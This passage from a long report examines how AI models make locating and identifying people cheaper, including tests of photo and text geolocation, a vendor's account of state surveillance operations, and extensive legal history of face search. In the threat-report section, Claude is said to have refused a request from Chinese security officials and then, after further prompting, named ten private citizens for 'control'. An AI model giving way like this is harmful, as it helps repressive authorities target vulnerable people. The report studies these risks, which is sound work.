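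The speed was more striking. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a human analyst 2.5 hours to read and much longer to analyse. Mythos Preview read and analysed a task in about 11 minutes on average, more than 13 times as fast as a human could read it. But the posts were repetitive and somewhat unnatural, and Anthropic treats the results as a comparison between models, not as a measure of how well they would do on real accounts.

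Another test used real people's writing. From a research collection of tweets from 2010, Anthropic selected 1,697 users who had a clear home area, defined as the centre of the cluster of points from which they tweeted most. It hid their names and coordinates, then gave each model a week of each user's posts and a search tool. The median error in locating these home areas was between 20 and 22 km for the three best models and 26 km for Kimi K3. Always guessing New York City would have given a median error of 727 km. When Anthropic gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 other users, the models did no better than that constant guess, which suggests they had not simply memorised the collection.

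A median error of 20 km is small enough to identify a metropolitan area, but not a house. For 135 of the users, or 8%, at least one of the six models came within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had more or less said where they were, for instance by naming a street, a venue or a university hall. Another 17 had revealed it indirectly, through clues such as slang, local events and sports teams, and Anthropic attributed the other 23 mostly to luck. So the models used indirect clues to locate only about 1% of all the users to within 1 km of home. But the 95 are the better example of practical obscurity, because they had been protected by the fact that nobody was likely to read a week of their posts to work out where they lived.

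These results may understate what a determined user could do. Anthropic blocked searches that quoted the posts, and suspects that a model with unrestricted search and several rounds to build a profile would do better.

Skilled hobbyists could already do much of this, which is the natural objection to the claim about cost. A few GeoGuessr champions can still match the best models on street scenes, and online volunteers locate photos for fun. But there are not many of them, they choose what to work on, and they can refuse to help a man find his ex-wife. A rough way to see what changes is to suppose that someone will attempt a search if

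p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to them and c is the cost, with V and c both measured in minutes of effort. If a search takes 150 minutes and succeeds half the time, only people who value the answer at more than 300 minutes will bother. If a model takes 11 minutes and succeeds a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to 44 minutes. A less accurate tool can therefore attract many more searchers.

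By the same reasoning, the objection is right about an obsessed stalker. V is so high for him that he would have spent his weekends on the search anyway, so the time saved matters less, although the model may still succeed where his own skill would have failed. Faster searches make the most difference to people acting on a whim and to organisations with long lists of targets.

### Who has used models this way

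Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, has a chapter on surveillance operations that the company detected and banned between January and July. In one case, a Chinese government unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from Catholic cardinals to private citizens, and each dossier had a section on leverage that officials could exploit.

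In another operation, someone aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to match identities across platforms, drawing on messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and to locate particular Uyghur people and businesses in Syria. The operator picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, who would be easier to pressure. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies. An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and got a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

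Claude refused some of this work, including requests for help with covert interrogation. In one case, it first refused to write a weekly report for Chinese security officials, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring.

These cases are good evidence that models make surveillance cheaper and that repressive governments take advantage of this. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making state surveillance more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so a lab cannot assume that only its newest models pose this risk. Klein also says that some of the banned users moved to open models.

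The cases are much weaker evidence about photos, because most of the work involved text, translation or writing software. In Mali, for example, a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on other models, so banning the consultant did not stop it. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so they cannot show how common such misuse is.

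They also provide little information about private stalkers, since the operators in the surveillance chapter were state-aligned groups, contractors and commercial vendors. A lab would probably find a stalker harder to notice. A state operation sends thousands of requests and may describe its purpose in them, whereas a stalker might ask one question about one photo, in the same words a curious friend would use.

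Privacy International's list of risks includes more of these private harms, such as gendered threats and doxxing, which is publishing someone's personal details, often their address, so that others can harass them. It also includes the risk that people may stop posting or going to protests if they think anyone can trace their pictures, even when nobody is pursuing them. Other entries, such as working out whether a particular photo was in a model's training data, would remain risks even if no model could tell where a photo was taken. The list does not measure how often any of these harms occur.

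### When the answer is wrong

Even the best models still place fewer than a quarter of ordinary photos within 1 km of where they were taken. These mistakes protect some people, because a stalker who gets the wrong city may give up.

A wrong answer usually does the searcher little harm, but it can seriously harm someone else. If a model gives an angry man the wrong address, he may turn up at the home of someone who has nothing to do with him. Anthropic's text test shows how plausible clues can lead to the wrong place. One user had written a memorial post that included their grandmother's surname. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview each searched surname or family history records, found the right metropolitan area for the family, and then chose places 87 to 95 km from the user's home. Anthropic had asked only where the user lived, but the models regularly tried to work out who people were in order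 to locate them.

Errors in a government file can do more lasting damage, because the subject may never see the file and so cannot correct it. A false link between two accounts could attach a dissident's posts to a stranger's name and put the stranger under suspicion, whereas a missed link leaves someone hidden. The F1 score does not reflect this difference. It equals 2T / (2T + F + M), where T is the number of correct links, F the number of false ones and M the number missed, so a false link lowers the score exactly as much as a missed one.

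Better accuracy would therefore help bystanders and hurt the people searchers are looking for. Errors reduce the harm to the intended targets, but they don't make a tool safe, because they also harm people who would otherwise not have been involved.

### Faces and places

Face search exposes people differently from photo geolocation because people can't easily change their faces. A woman can move house or change her phone number, but the same face appears in all of her photos, including those other people took. One search can therefore connect a dating profile, a protest photo and a staff page with her full name, and the number of photos it can connect grows every year.

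A photo taken from a bedroom window can reveal where someone lives, and anyone who works out the address can go there without knowing the person's name. Photos of a gym or a child's school can be almost as dangerous, because people return to these places at predictable times. Other locations often matter only briefly. A beach photo from last August, for example, shows only where someone was then.

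Whether face search or location inference is more dangerous depends on what the searcher already knows. A violent former partner knows the victim's name and face, so face search may add little unless it finds new pictures, but location inference could tell him where the victim is. Face search is more useful to a man who has secretly photographed a stranger on a train, or to police who want to punish demonstrators, because they already know where the people were and want to know who they are.

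Face search generally does broader damage because it can link a whole life together and victims cannot change their faces, but location poses the more immediate physical danger. The two are worse together, because face search can gather a person's scattered photos and geolocation can work out where each was taken. With dates added, the result is a partial record of movements like the one in *Carpenter*, except that no phone company holds it and no judge has to approve the search. It would contain far fewer points than a phone's records, but as the Court observed in *Chatrie*, a few visits can be enough. A general-purpose model that refuses to name anyone can still do the geolocation if the user gets the photos from a face search engine.

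## What courts and regulators decided about face search

Companies have offered face-matching products since about 2010, so American, Canadian and European authorities have had time to decide many cases about them. Most of the decisions depended on one step in how the technology works.

### The steps of a face search

1. **Collect photos.** Facebook's came from its own users. Clearview's come from programs that crawl social networks, news sites and public registers and download every image that contains a face, as Vlačihová describes in *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on the company.
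2. **Compute templates.** Software turns each face into a face template, a list of numbers that describes features such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw.
3. **Match.** The system computes a template for a new photo and compares it with the stored ones. Clearview returns the matching photos with links to the pages they came from, which often give a name.

A common way to compare two templates, x and y, is cosine similarity:

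s(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The result is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction, and the system reports a match when s exceeds a chosen threshold. A low threshold matches strangers who look alike, and a high one misses photos of the right person. Larger databases produce more false matches. If a fraction f of comparisons between different people wrongly pass the threshold, a search of N photos produces about f × N false matches. An error rate of one in a million is excellent for unlocking a phone, but a search of 60 billion photos, roughly what Clearview claims to hold, would produce about 60,000 false matches. A face search engine therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or has to show only the closest few candidates.

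The second step matters most legally. Vlačihová explains that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an ordinary photo becomes biometric data only when an algorithm extracts the template. Illinois law makes a similar distinction.

### Illinois and its consent rule

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, but not photographs. Before a private company obtains covered data, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell them.

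Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a theme park pass, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. This matters for face search because someone whose face template is in a database usually has no way to prove that this harmed them.

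In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court held that each scan was a separate violation, which greatly increased what companies could owe under the law. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers scanned their fingerprints to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. ArentFox Schiff's *Damages-Limiting Amendment to BIPA Applies Retroactively* quotes the company's warning of "annihilative liability".

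Illinois changed the law in August 2024 so that a company commits only one violation when it repeatedly takes the same identifier from the same person by the same method. Someone who scanned a finger 1,000 times could have claimed $1 million for negligence before the change, and can now claim $1,000. On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the federal appeals court for Illinois applied the limit to cases already pending when the state passed it (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree, because this is a federal court's reading of a state law.

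The amendment helps employers much more than it helps face search companies. An employer's liability used to grow each day as the same few thousand people scanned their fingers, but a face search company's liability grows with the number of people in its database. A company holding templates of five million Illinois residents could still owe $5 billion at the lower rate of $1,000 per person.

BIPA also applies whether or not a product identifies anyone. Amazon's virtual try-on tool shows shoppers how a product would look on their own faces. In 2025 a federal appeals court let Illinois users sue as a group over face geometry they say Amazon collected through the tool, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class Comprised Of Customers Who Used* (2025). The court did not decide whether Amazon broke the law. Google had declined to release a search engine for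 strangers' faces, but it still paid $100 million to settle a BIPA case over how its photo app grouped pictures by face.

### Facebook's photo tagging

Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions in 2010. When someone uploaded a photo, the software computed templates for the faces in it, compared them with stored templates and suggested which friends to tag. Tag Suggestions was a much narrower product than Clearview's because a user could not upload a picture of a stranger and get a name.

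Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015. Facebook replied that they had suffered no concrete injury, which federal courts require to hear a case. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that creating a template without consent "invades an individual's private affairs and concrete interests". Drawing on *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's ruling on phone location records, the judges reasoned that once Facebook had someone's template, it could recognise that person in any of the hundreds of millions of photos uploaded each day and work out when they had been at a particular place. The injury was therefore complete at the second step, when Facebook created the template, before it had misused the template or made a mistake with it.

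Facebook offered $550 million to settle. The trial judge doubted that this was enough, and in February 2021 he approved $650 million. Nearly seven million people were eligible, so even at the negligence rate the company could have owed about $7 billion. Fewer than a quarter filed claims, and those who did received at least $345 each. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default for users who had not opted in, and to delete the templates of the people covered unless they consented.

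In November 2021 the company, by then renamed Meta, shut down the system worldwide and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. Over a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, and the shutdown removed a feature that told blind users which friends were in a photo. Meta attributed the decision to public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. The lawsuit had ended only months earlier and probably contributed, but Meta's explanation doesn't show how much.

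After the shutdown, Meta kept DeepFace, the software that computed the templates. In 2024 it began using face matching again to detect scam advertisements that feature celebrities. Deleting a face database stops searches, but a company can build another if it keeps its photos and software.

Meta was still liable for its past use of face recognition after shutting it down. Texas also has a biometric consent law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general sued about three months after Meta announced the shutdown, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years without admitting wrongdoing. That was more than twice the Illinois settlement and about three days of Meta's revenue that year.

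### Clearview in the American courts

Clearview started in 2017. Unlike Facebook, it collected other companies' photos without asking the companies or the people pictured, and sold face searches to identify strangers. Few people had heard of it until The New York Times exposed it in January 2020. By then its customers had included private businesses, among them Walmart and Bank of America, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

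The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under BIPA in an Illinois state court, and the two sides settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Compliance would require written releases from the people in the database, so the ban closes off most private sales nationwide. Clearview also had to stop serving state and local agencies in Illinois for five years and let Illinois residents opt out.

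BIPA, the strictest biometric law in the United States, mainly changed who could buy a face search from Clearview. The settlement left the company free to sell to the federal government and to police outside Illinois. The law does not apply to government agencies, or to contractors while they work for Illinois's state or local agencies.

Other lawsuits became a single federal class action on behalf of almost everyone in the country whose face was online. According to Judge Hamilton's appeals court opinion in *In re: Clearview AI* (2026), the mediator said Clearview could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars, so the lawyers negotiated a share of the company instead. The people in the database would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master would have until September 2027 to sell the stake or demand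 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. At a valuation of $225 million, the stake was worth about $51.75 million.

All eight original class representatives refused to agree to the settlement. The lead lawyers replaced them with four others, and the trial court approved the deal in March 2025. Two people in the database, represented by the campaign group Public Citizen, appealed. According to Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, they objected that the settlement in effect required victims to endorse the activity they were suing over, because victims would receive more if Clearview sold more searches.

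On 13 July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval, but for a different reason. Each Illinois resident was to get ten shares of the fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get one share. The judges saw no inherent problem with paying victims in equity or with letting Clearview carry on unchanged. The case has gone back to the trial court, so the 23% stake that many accounts still describe as the outcome is no longer in force.

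The opinion also shows how weakly American law restricts face search outside a few states. Hamilton wrote that the people who appealed had "not identified any statutes that Clearview's current business practices clearly violate". He called the nationwide claim speculative. It rested on unjust enrichment, a general rule against profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. The plaintiffs alleged only that Clearview had gathered and analysed photos already on public websites, not that it had hacked anything. When states have passed new biometric laws, Clearview has extended its opt-out scheme to them or stopped doing business there.

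### The free speech defence

Clearview argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, entitled it to do all this. It said that anyone may compare two public photos and say that they show the same person, and that Clearview does the same thing faster. It also argued that a search result is a statement about which photos match, so if the state can require consent before a company analyses public information, it can restrict what the company can say.

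The defence is serious. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacies' prescription records, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Ordinary search engines also copy and index public pages without asking everyone mentioned on them.

In August 2021 the Illinois judge in the ACLU's case accepted part of this argument. She ruled that making templates deserves some protection because it is a step towards producing Clearview's results. But BIPA applies regardless of the message a company wants to convey, so she used the test for laws that regulate conduct and restrict speech only as a side effect. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. She found that BIPA passed because people cannot replace their faces if someone misuses the data, and because the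 law required consent only for the templates. Clearview could still collect public photos and publish its opinions about them. The federal judge in the class action reached the same conclusion in February 2022.

These rulings depend on the difference between a photo and a template, and a broader law might not survive a challenge as easily. In 2025, a court in Alberta, Canada, found that the province's privacy law unjustifiably limited freedom of expression because its consent rule was broad enough to cover ordinary search engines. This helped Clearview little, because the court also upheld the regulator's finding that the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting the faces. Both American rulings came from trial courts at an early stage, and the ACLU settlement ended the state case before an appeals court could consider the question.

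### European fines and the problem of collecting them

European law is stricter on Clearview because it covers collecting photos as well as extracting biometric data from them. The GDPR requires a legal basis for processing any personal data, including a plain photo, and prohibits most processing of biometric data that can identify people. Vlačihová recounts that when France's regulator ruled against Clearview in 2021, it found that people who post photos do not reasonably expect a company to use them to build a face recognition system for police. This reasoning is close to Nissenbaum's view of privacy.

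In May 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for several breaches involving its database. *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview because of illegal data*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, says that the company had no legal basis for processing the photos, processed biometric data unlawfully, failed to inform the people concerned, ignored two requests from people who wanted to see their data, and appointed no representative in the EU. Italy, Greece and France had each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added a further fine in 2023 after Clearview failed to act on the first decision, and Greece could not deliver its ruling to the company.

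According to noyb, the fines in these countries come to roughly €100 million, and Clearview has neither challenged nor complied with them. Clearview argues that EU law does not apply to it because it has no premises or clients in the EU (Fortune, 2024). Regulators have found no way to collect from the company, which keeps its money and staff in the United States.

In October 2025 noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison, Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports. Criminal procedure would let authorities act across the EU, and the risk would be greatest for executives who travelled there. There was no public sign of charges by late 2026.

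### The British and Canadian appeals

In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop processing UK residents' data. Clearview contested the decision, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no power to impose the fine or the order, because Clearview served only foreign law enforcement.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. UK law applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview argued that it only kept a database and that any monitoring was done by its customers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the ICO's lawyers replied that a video camera in a hotel lobby monitors the guests even if nobody is watching the screen, because the recording is there when someone needs it. The judges accepted that gathering,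 sorting and storing such revealing data was itself monitoring. They added that even if it were not, the law would still apply because Clearview's work was related to its customers' monitoring. The tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour, whether its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts it outside the law's scope. Privacy International, which joined the case on the ICO's side, argues that only governments can claim a foreign-state exemption. Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end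 its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

By early December, more than four years after the fine, the court had apparently still not ruled on whether the regulator had the power to impose it. Even if Clearview loses, the case will return to the first tribunal, which has yet to decide whether the company broke the law.

Canada has got further with Clearview. The company left the country in July 2020 under pressure from regulators, but kept collecting Canadians' photos. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop offering its service in the province, and to do its best to stop collecting residents' faces and delete those it had collected without consent. The province's highest court upheld the order in February 2026 (Carters, *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI*, 2026). According to the law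 firm Osler, the judges found a real connection between the province and Clearview's online activities, even though the company no longer marketed itself there.

Clearview said it could not identify photos of British Columbians in order to delete them. The commissioner asked why not, since Clearview had told a court in Illinois that it could take such steps there. Biometric Update reports that a lower court dismissed Clearview's claim about British Columbians as a "bald assertion". The court also agreed that social media profiles did not count as "publicly available" information, which companies may use without consent. Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal, and the two sides were still filing arguments in June 2026.

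### Europe's ban on scraping

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through the "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. "Untargeted" here means that the program takes every face it finds instead of looking for a particular person. Clearview's face matcher relies on untargeted scraping but is itself a targeted capability, because Clearview set out to build it.

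The AI Act's ban avoids much of the argument over consent, since nobody has to show that a particular person objected. But it may not apply to some companies outside the EU, because the Act is mainly limited to systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output someone uses there. A company that builds its database in America and serves only American police could argue that the ban doesn't cover it, even if half the faces are European. The GDPR suits this case better because its test depends on where the people being monitored are.

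### Orders to delete models and stop matching

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has no biometric law to enforce, so it relies on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its two main orders on face recognition are settlements that deal with different steps.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped users' photos by face and turned it on for everyone. From 2018 it asked users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU for permission. Its help pages implied that all users had this choice, but users elsewhere could not turn the feature off until April 2019. The company also used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses.

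The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the face templates of users who had not given consent, along with every face recognition model and algorithm it had developed from their photos. The order imposed no fine, but deletion may hurt a company that wants to sell a model more than a fine would, because it removes the benefit of having broken the rules. Meta paid $650 million to people in Illinois but kept DeepFace.

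The FTC's December 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is unusual because it concerns the third step. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to warn staff when a suspected shoplifter came in. According to the FTC, it didn't test the system's accuracy, used poor-quality images and barely trained its staff. In less than a week, the system produced more than 900 alerts for one person in over 130 shops across the country. Employees followed customers around, searched them or told them to leave. False alarms were more common in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system years earlier.

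Otherwise, mistaken matches have reached the courts mainly through wrongful-arrest suits, such as the Kentucky case against a detective reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

### What the penalties achieved

| Case | What drew the penalty | In use from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Illinois | Templates without consent | 2010 | $650 million (2021) |
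| Facebook, Texas | Templates without consent | 2010 | $1.4 billion (2024) |
| Everalbum | Templates and training without consent, misleading users | 2017 | Deletion of models (2021) |
| Rite Aid | Careless use of matches | 2012 | Five-year ban (2023) |
| Clearview, UK | Collecting photos and computing templates | 2017 | £7.5 million (2022), under appeal |
| Clearview, Netherlands | Collecting photos and computing templates | 2017 | €30.5 million (2024) |

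Authorities acted against Rite Aid over what happened after a match, and against every other company in the table for collecting faces or computing templates without permission. None of them had to prove that anyone had used a search to stalk or harass somebody, which made the cases possible to win. The penalties are therefore little evidence of how much harm face search does, and a company that obtained proper consent could have offered the same search lawfully.

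Enforcement took years, partly because people can't object to a face template they don't know exists. The FTC issued its order four years after Everalbum launched its feature, and Facebook paid Texas 14 years after launching its own. Clearview operated for about three years before a newspaper exposed it, and by then it held some three billion photos. It now claims more than 60 billion, a roughly twentyfold increase during the years when authorities were pursuing the company.

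The effect of legal action depended heavily on the company. Meta had plenty of money, offices in the places whose laws it had broken, and a business that did not need face recognition, so it paid and gave up the product. Large fines had much less effect on Clearview, which had little money, no presence in Europe and nothing else to sell. Clearview was valued at $225 million in January 2024, after most of the European fines, which suggests that investors did not expect it to pay them.

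The restrictions on Clearview's customers worked better. The ACLU settlement ended Clearview's sales to private companies, so a shop can no longer buy access to identify its shoppers. Contracts are also fairly easy for outsiders to detect, unlike searches. But private access to face search continues through PimEyes, a site open to the public.

Government agencies can still buy access to Clearview. Cushing and Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, list it among the surveillance tools US immigration enforcement was paying for in July 2026. The trial court in the class action noted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. But government agencies are also the customers with the most power over the people they search for. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that the company's newest prototype would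 automatically research a matched person's online identity, background and associates.

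## Whether those rules reach general-purpose models

Most penalties for face search were for collecting faces or computing templates, but a general-purpose model does not need a searchable store of templates. When a user uploads a photo, the model converts it into long lists of numbers, called internal features, and uses them to write its answer.

Two situations test how far existing law extends: a chatbot names a private person from her face, or it gives the street where someone took a photo of her. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either.

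### Whether a model's internal features are a face scan

How the chatbot found the name affects whether biometric law applies. If it read a name badge or found a caption through web search, it didn't need to measure her face, and the law probably doesn't apply. If it sent the photo to a face search engine, the engine's operator made the face template. The hard case is a model that can recognise her face on its own because its training linked similar photos to her name.

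BIPA covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs. Cahoy, in *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*, reports that a federal judge declined to extend this exclusion to face data extracted from a photo. Courts in other Illinois cases had ruled the same way, so the point is nearly settled. It is still unclear whether a model's features are face data of this kind.

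The closest appeals court ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook's tagging software turned each face into a string of numbers called a "face signature". The software compared the signature with the stored templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted it, all within a fraction of a second.

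The judges held that BIPA protects people who have no relationship with the company, but that a face scan counts only if it can identify someone. A Facebook product manager had testified that the company could not identify non-users from their face signatures, and Zellmer offered little evidence to the contrary. He showed that the signatures could predict age and gender, but the software had matched him to a woman.

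Facebook won because its signatures could not identify Zellmer, as it had no template linking his face to his name. A lab could cite this ruling, since its model's features are also short-lived and abstract. But a chatbot that names a woman has identified her, because its weights link her face to her name. The lab might reply that the features identify nobody without the weights, but the same is true of any face template without a record to compare it with.

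A lab could face a claim under BIPA even if it trains its model to almost always decline to name people it can recognise. The Ninth Circuit relied on an Illinois ruling that BIPA applies if a company's face scans could identify someone, even if the company doesn't use them to do so. In such a case, the lab's own test results would be useful evidence for the plaintiff.

Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, suggests measuring whether features can identify people. The paper compares the features that 14 vision models compute for pairs of face photos. It sets a threshold that wrongly accepts a fixed share of pairs showing different people, then counts how many true matches each model misses. US identity standards allow one false match in 10,000 and recommend missing fewer than 5% of true matches. The best face recognisers miss under 1% at that setting. Age estimators missed far more, even when Marshalkin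 allowed 100 times as many false matches.

Marshalkin works for a company that sells age estimation, and a result about age estimators doesn't show that the same is true of a VLM that has learned names. But a lab could run the same test on its own model.

### Who controls the data

BIPA applies only to a company that possesses, collects or otherwise obtains the data. The Seventh Circuit's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (7 August 2026) concerned a photo app that made face templates on customers' phones. The court held that the law requires control over the data, and that supplying the software isn't enough. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the templates were stored anywhere other than the phones or that Samsung could use them. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) notes that companies whose servers receive the data will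 probably need a different defence.

A hosted chatbot computes its features on servers that the lab controls or rents, so the lab could not easily use Samsung's defence. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether holding the features for a moment counts as collecting them, so that question remains untested.

If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the lab never receives the photo, so the Samsung ruling probably protects the lab. The user may then be the one collecting the data, and BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals. The law therefore applies mainly to labs that host their models and can monitor and change them, and hardly at all to labs that have given up that control by releasing the weights.

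### The nearest pending cases

A class action against Google could decide whether a general-purpose model makes a face scan just by editing a photo. John Adams, an Illinois resident, asked Google's Gemini to turn a close-up of his face into a professional profile picture. According to the Illinois radio station Cities 92.9, his suit alleges that Gemini scanned his face without the written consent BIPA requires. He doesn't allege that Gemini identified him. Google had not responded when the station reported the case in March 2026.

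Cases about narrower tools have mostly favoured plaintiffs so far. On 4 June 2026, a federal judge let a customer sue MAC Cosmetics because the face scans in its virtual make-up tool could plausibly identify people (Wood, 2026, *MAC Must Face Customer's Makeup Try-On BIPA Suit*). In another case, Meta said that it neither stored biometric data nor used it to identify anyone, but the judge let the case continue because the plaintiffs alleged that setting up an account linked names to face scans (Nelson Mullins, *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected*).

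X won a similar dispute over PhotoDNA, a program it used to detect nudity and other banned content by computing a digital signature of each image. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) explains that the judge dismissed the claim partly because the signature could not re-identify the man who sued. All three judges ruled before hearing evidence, so the decisions show which allegations are enough to start a case, but not how a claim over a VLM would fare at trial.

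### Purpose under the GDPR

Marshalkin separates two GDPR tests for face data. Data are biometric if technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. They fall into a special category, with much stricter rules, only if someone processes them to identify a person. The UK's regulator adds that biometric data count as such however briefly they exist.

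This second test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the user supplies much of the purpose. If a user asks who a woman is and the chatbot names her from her face, the purpose is plainly identification. The special-category rules then probably apply, and the lab would usually need her explicit consent, which it has no way to get. If the user asks only what she is wearing, the model may compute much the same features for a different purpose. Under European guidance from 2020, systems that classify people without making templates to identify them fall outside the special category.

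Refusals should therefore help a lab more in Europe than in Illinois, because they change the purpose of the processing even if the model keeps the ability. Regulators have not yet said whether they accept this argument for VLMs.

### Whether the weights are a face database

The AI Act's scraping ban matters here only if a model's weights count as a face recognition database. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's guidelines define a database as any collection of data specially organised so that a computer can search it and retrieve items quickly. It may be temporary or spread over many places, and face recognition need not be its only use.

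Ordinary model weights probably do not count as a face database and so fall outside the ban, though no court has tested this. Nobody can list the faces in a set of weights or retrieve the original photos on demand, and the developer did not organise the weights for searching. The guidelines also exempt scraping faces to train models that generate fictitious people, which suggests that training on faces does not by itself create a face database. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a tool that gathers several billion facial images from social media. The argument for counting weights as a database is that a model can take in a face and return a name.

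The GDPR may still apply to a model's weights. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, including by asking the model questions, is insignificant. A model that names private people from photos would be unlikely to pass that test.

### Where the law stands on a street name

No biometric statute applies to the second case, because a view from a window is not a measurement of anyone's body or behaviour. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI interpret biometric data broadly, to include gait and keystrokes, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Even that interpretation does not cover background details such as roof tiles. The same is true if the photo also shows her face, as long as the model used only the background.

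The GDPR is the law most likely to reach general-purpose models. It covers any information about an identifiable person and lists location data as an example, so if a model infers which street an identified woman is on, that is personal data. If the photo shows an abortion clinic or a mosque, the answer may also reveal her health or religion. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data revealing such facts indirectly can belong to the GDPR's special categories of personal data.

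The GDPR doesn't prohibit such inferences altogether. A lab would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the woman's interests and rights. That balance is untested for a single answer about a photo. Privacy International warns of gaps in accountability and calls for harmonised ways to assess and reduce the risks.

US state privacy laws regulate "precise geolocation", but their wording fits phone tracking much better than inference from a photo:

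| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 1,850 feet (564 m) | 1,750 feet (533 m) |
| Source of the data | "derived from a device" | "derived from technology" |
| Main difficulty for photos | Unclear whether a photo's background counts as data from a device | Data must "directly" identify a person's location, and the content of communications is excluded |

Whether inference from an image counts is therefore open to argument in both states. A camera is a device and a VLM is technology, so a regulator could argue that it does. But an answer based on road markings is not very direct, and it shows where someone took a photo, not necessarily where the person in it is now. Accuracy is another obstacle, because even the best models place fewer than a quarter of ordinary photos within 1 km, and both legal radii are little more than half that distance.

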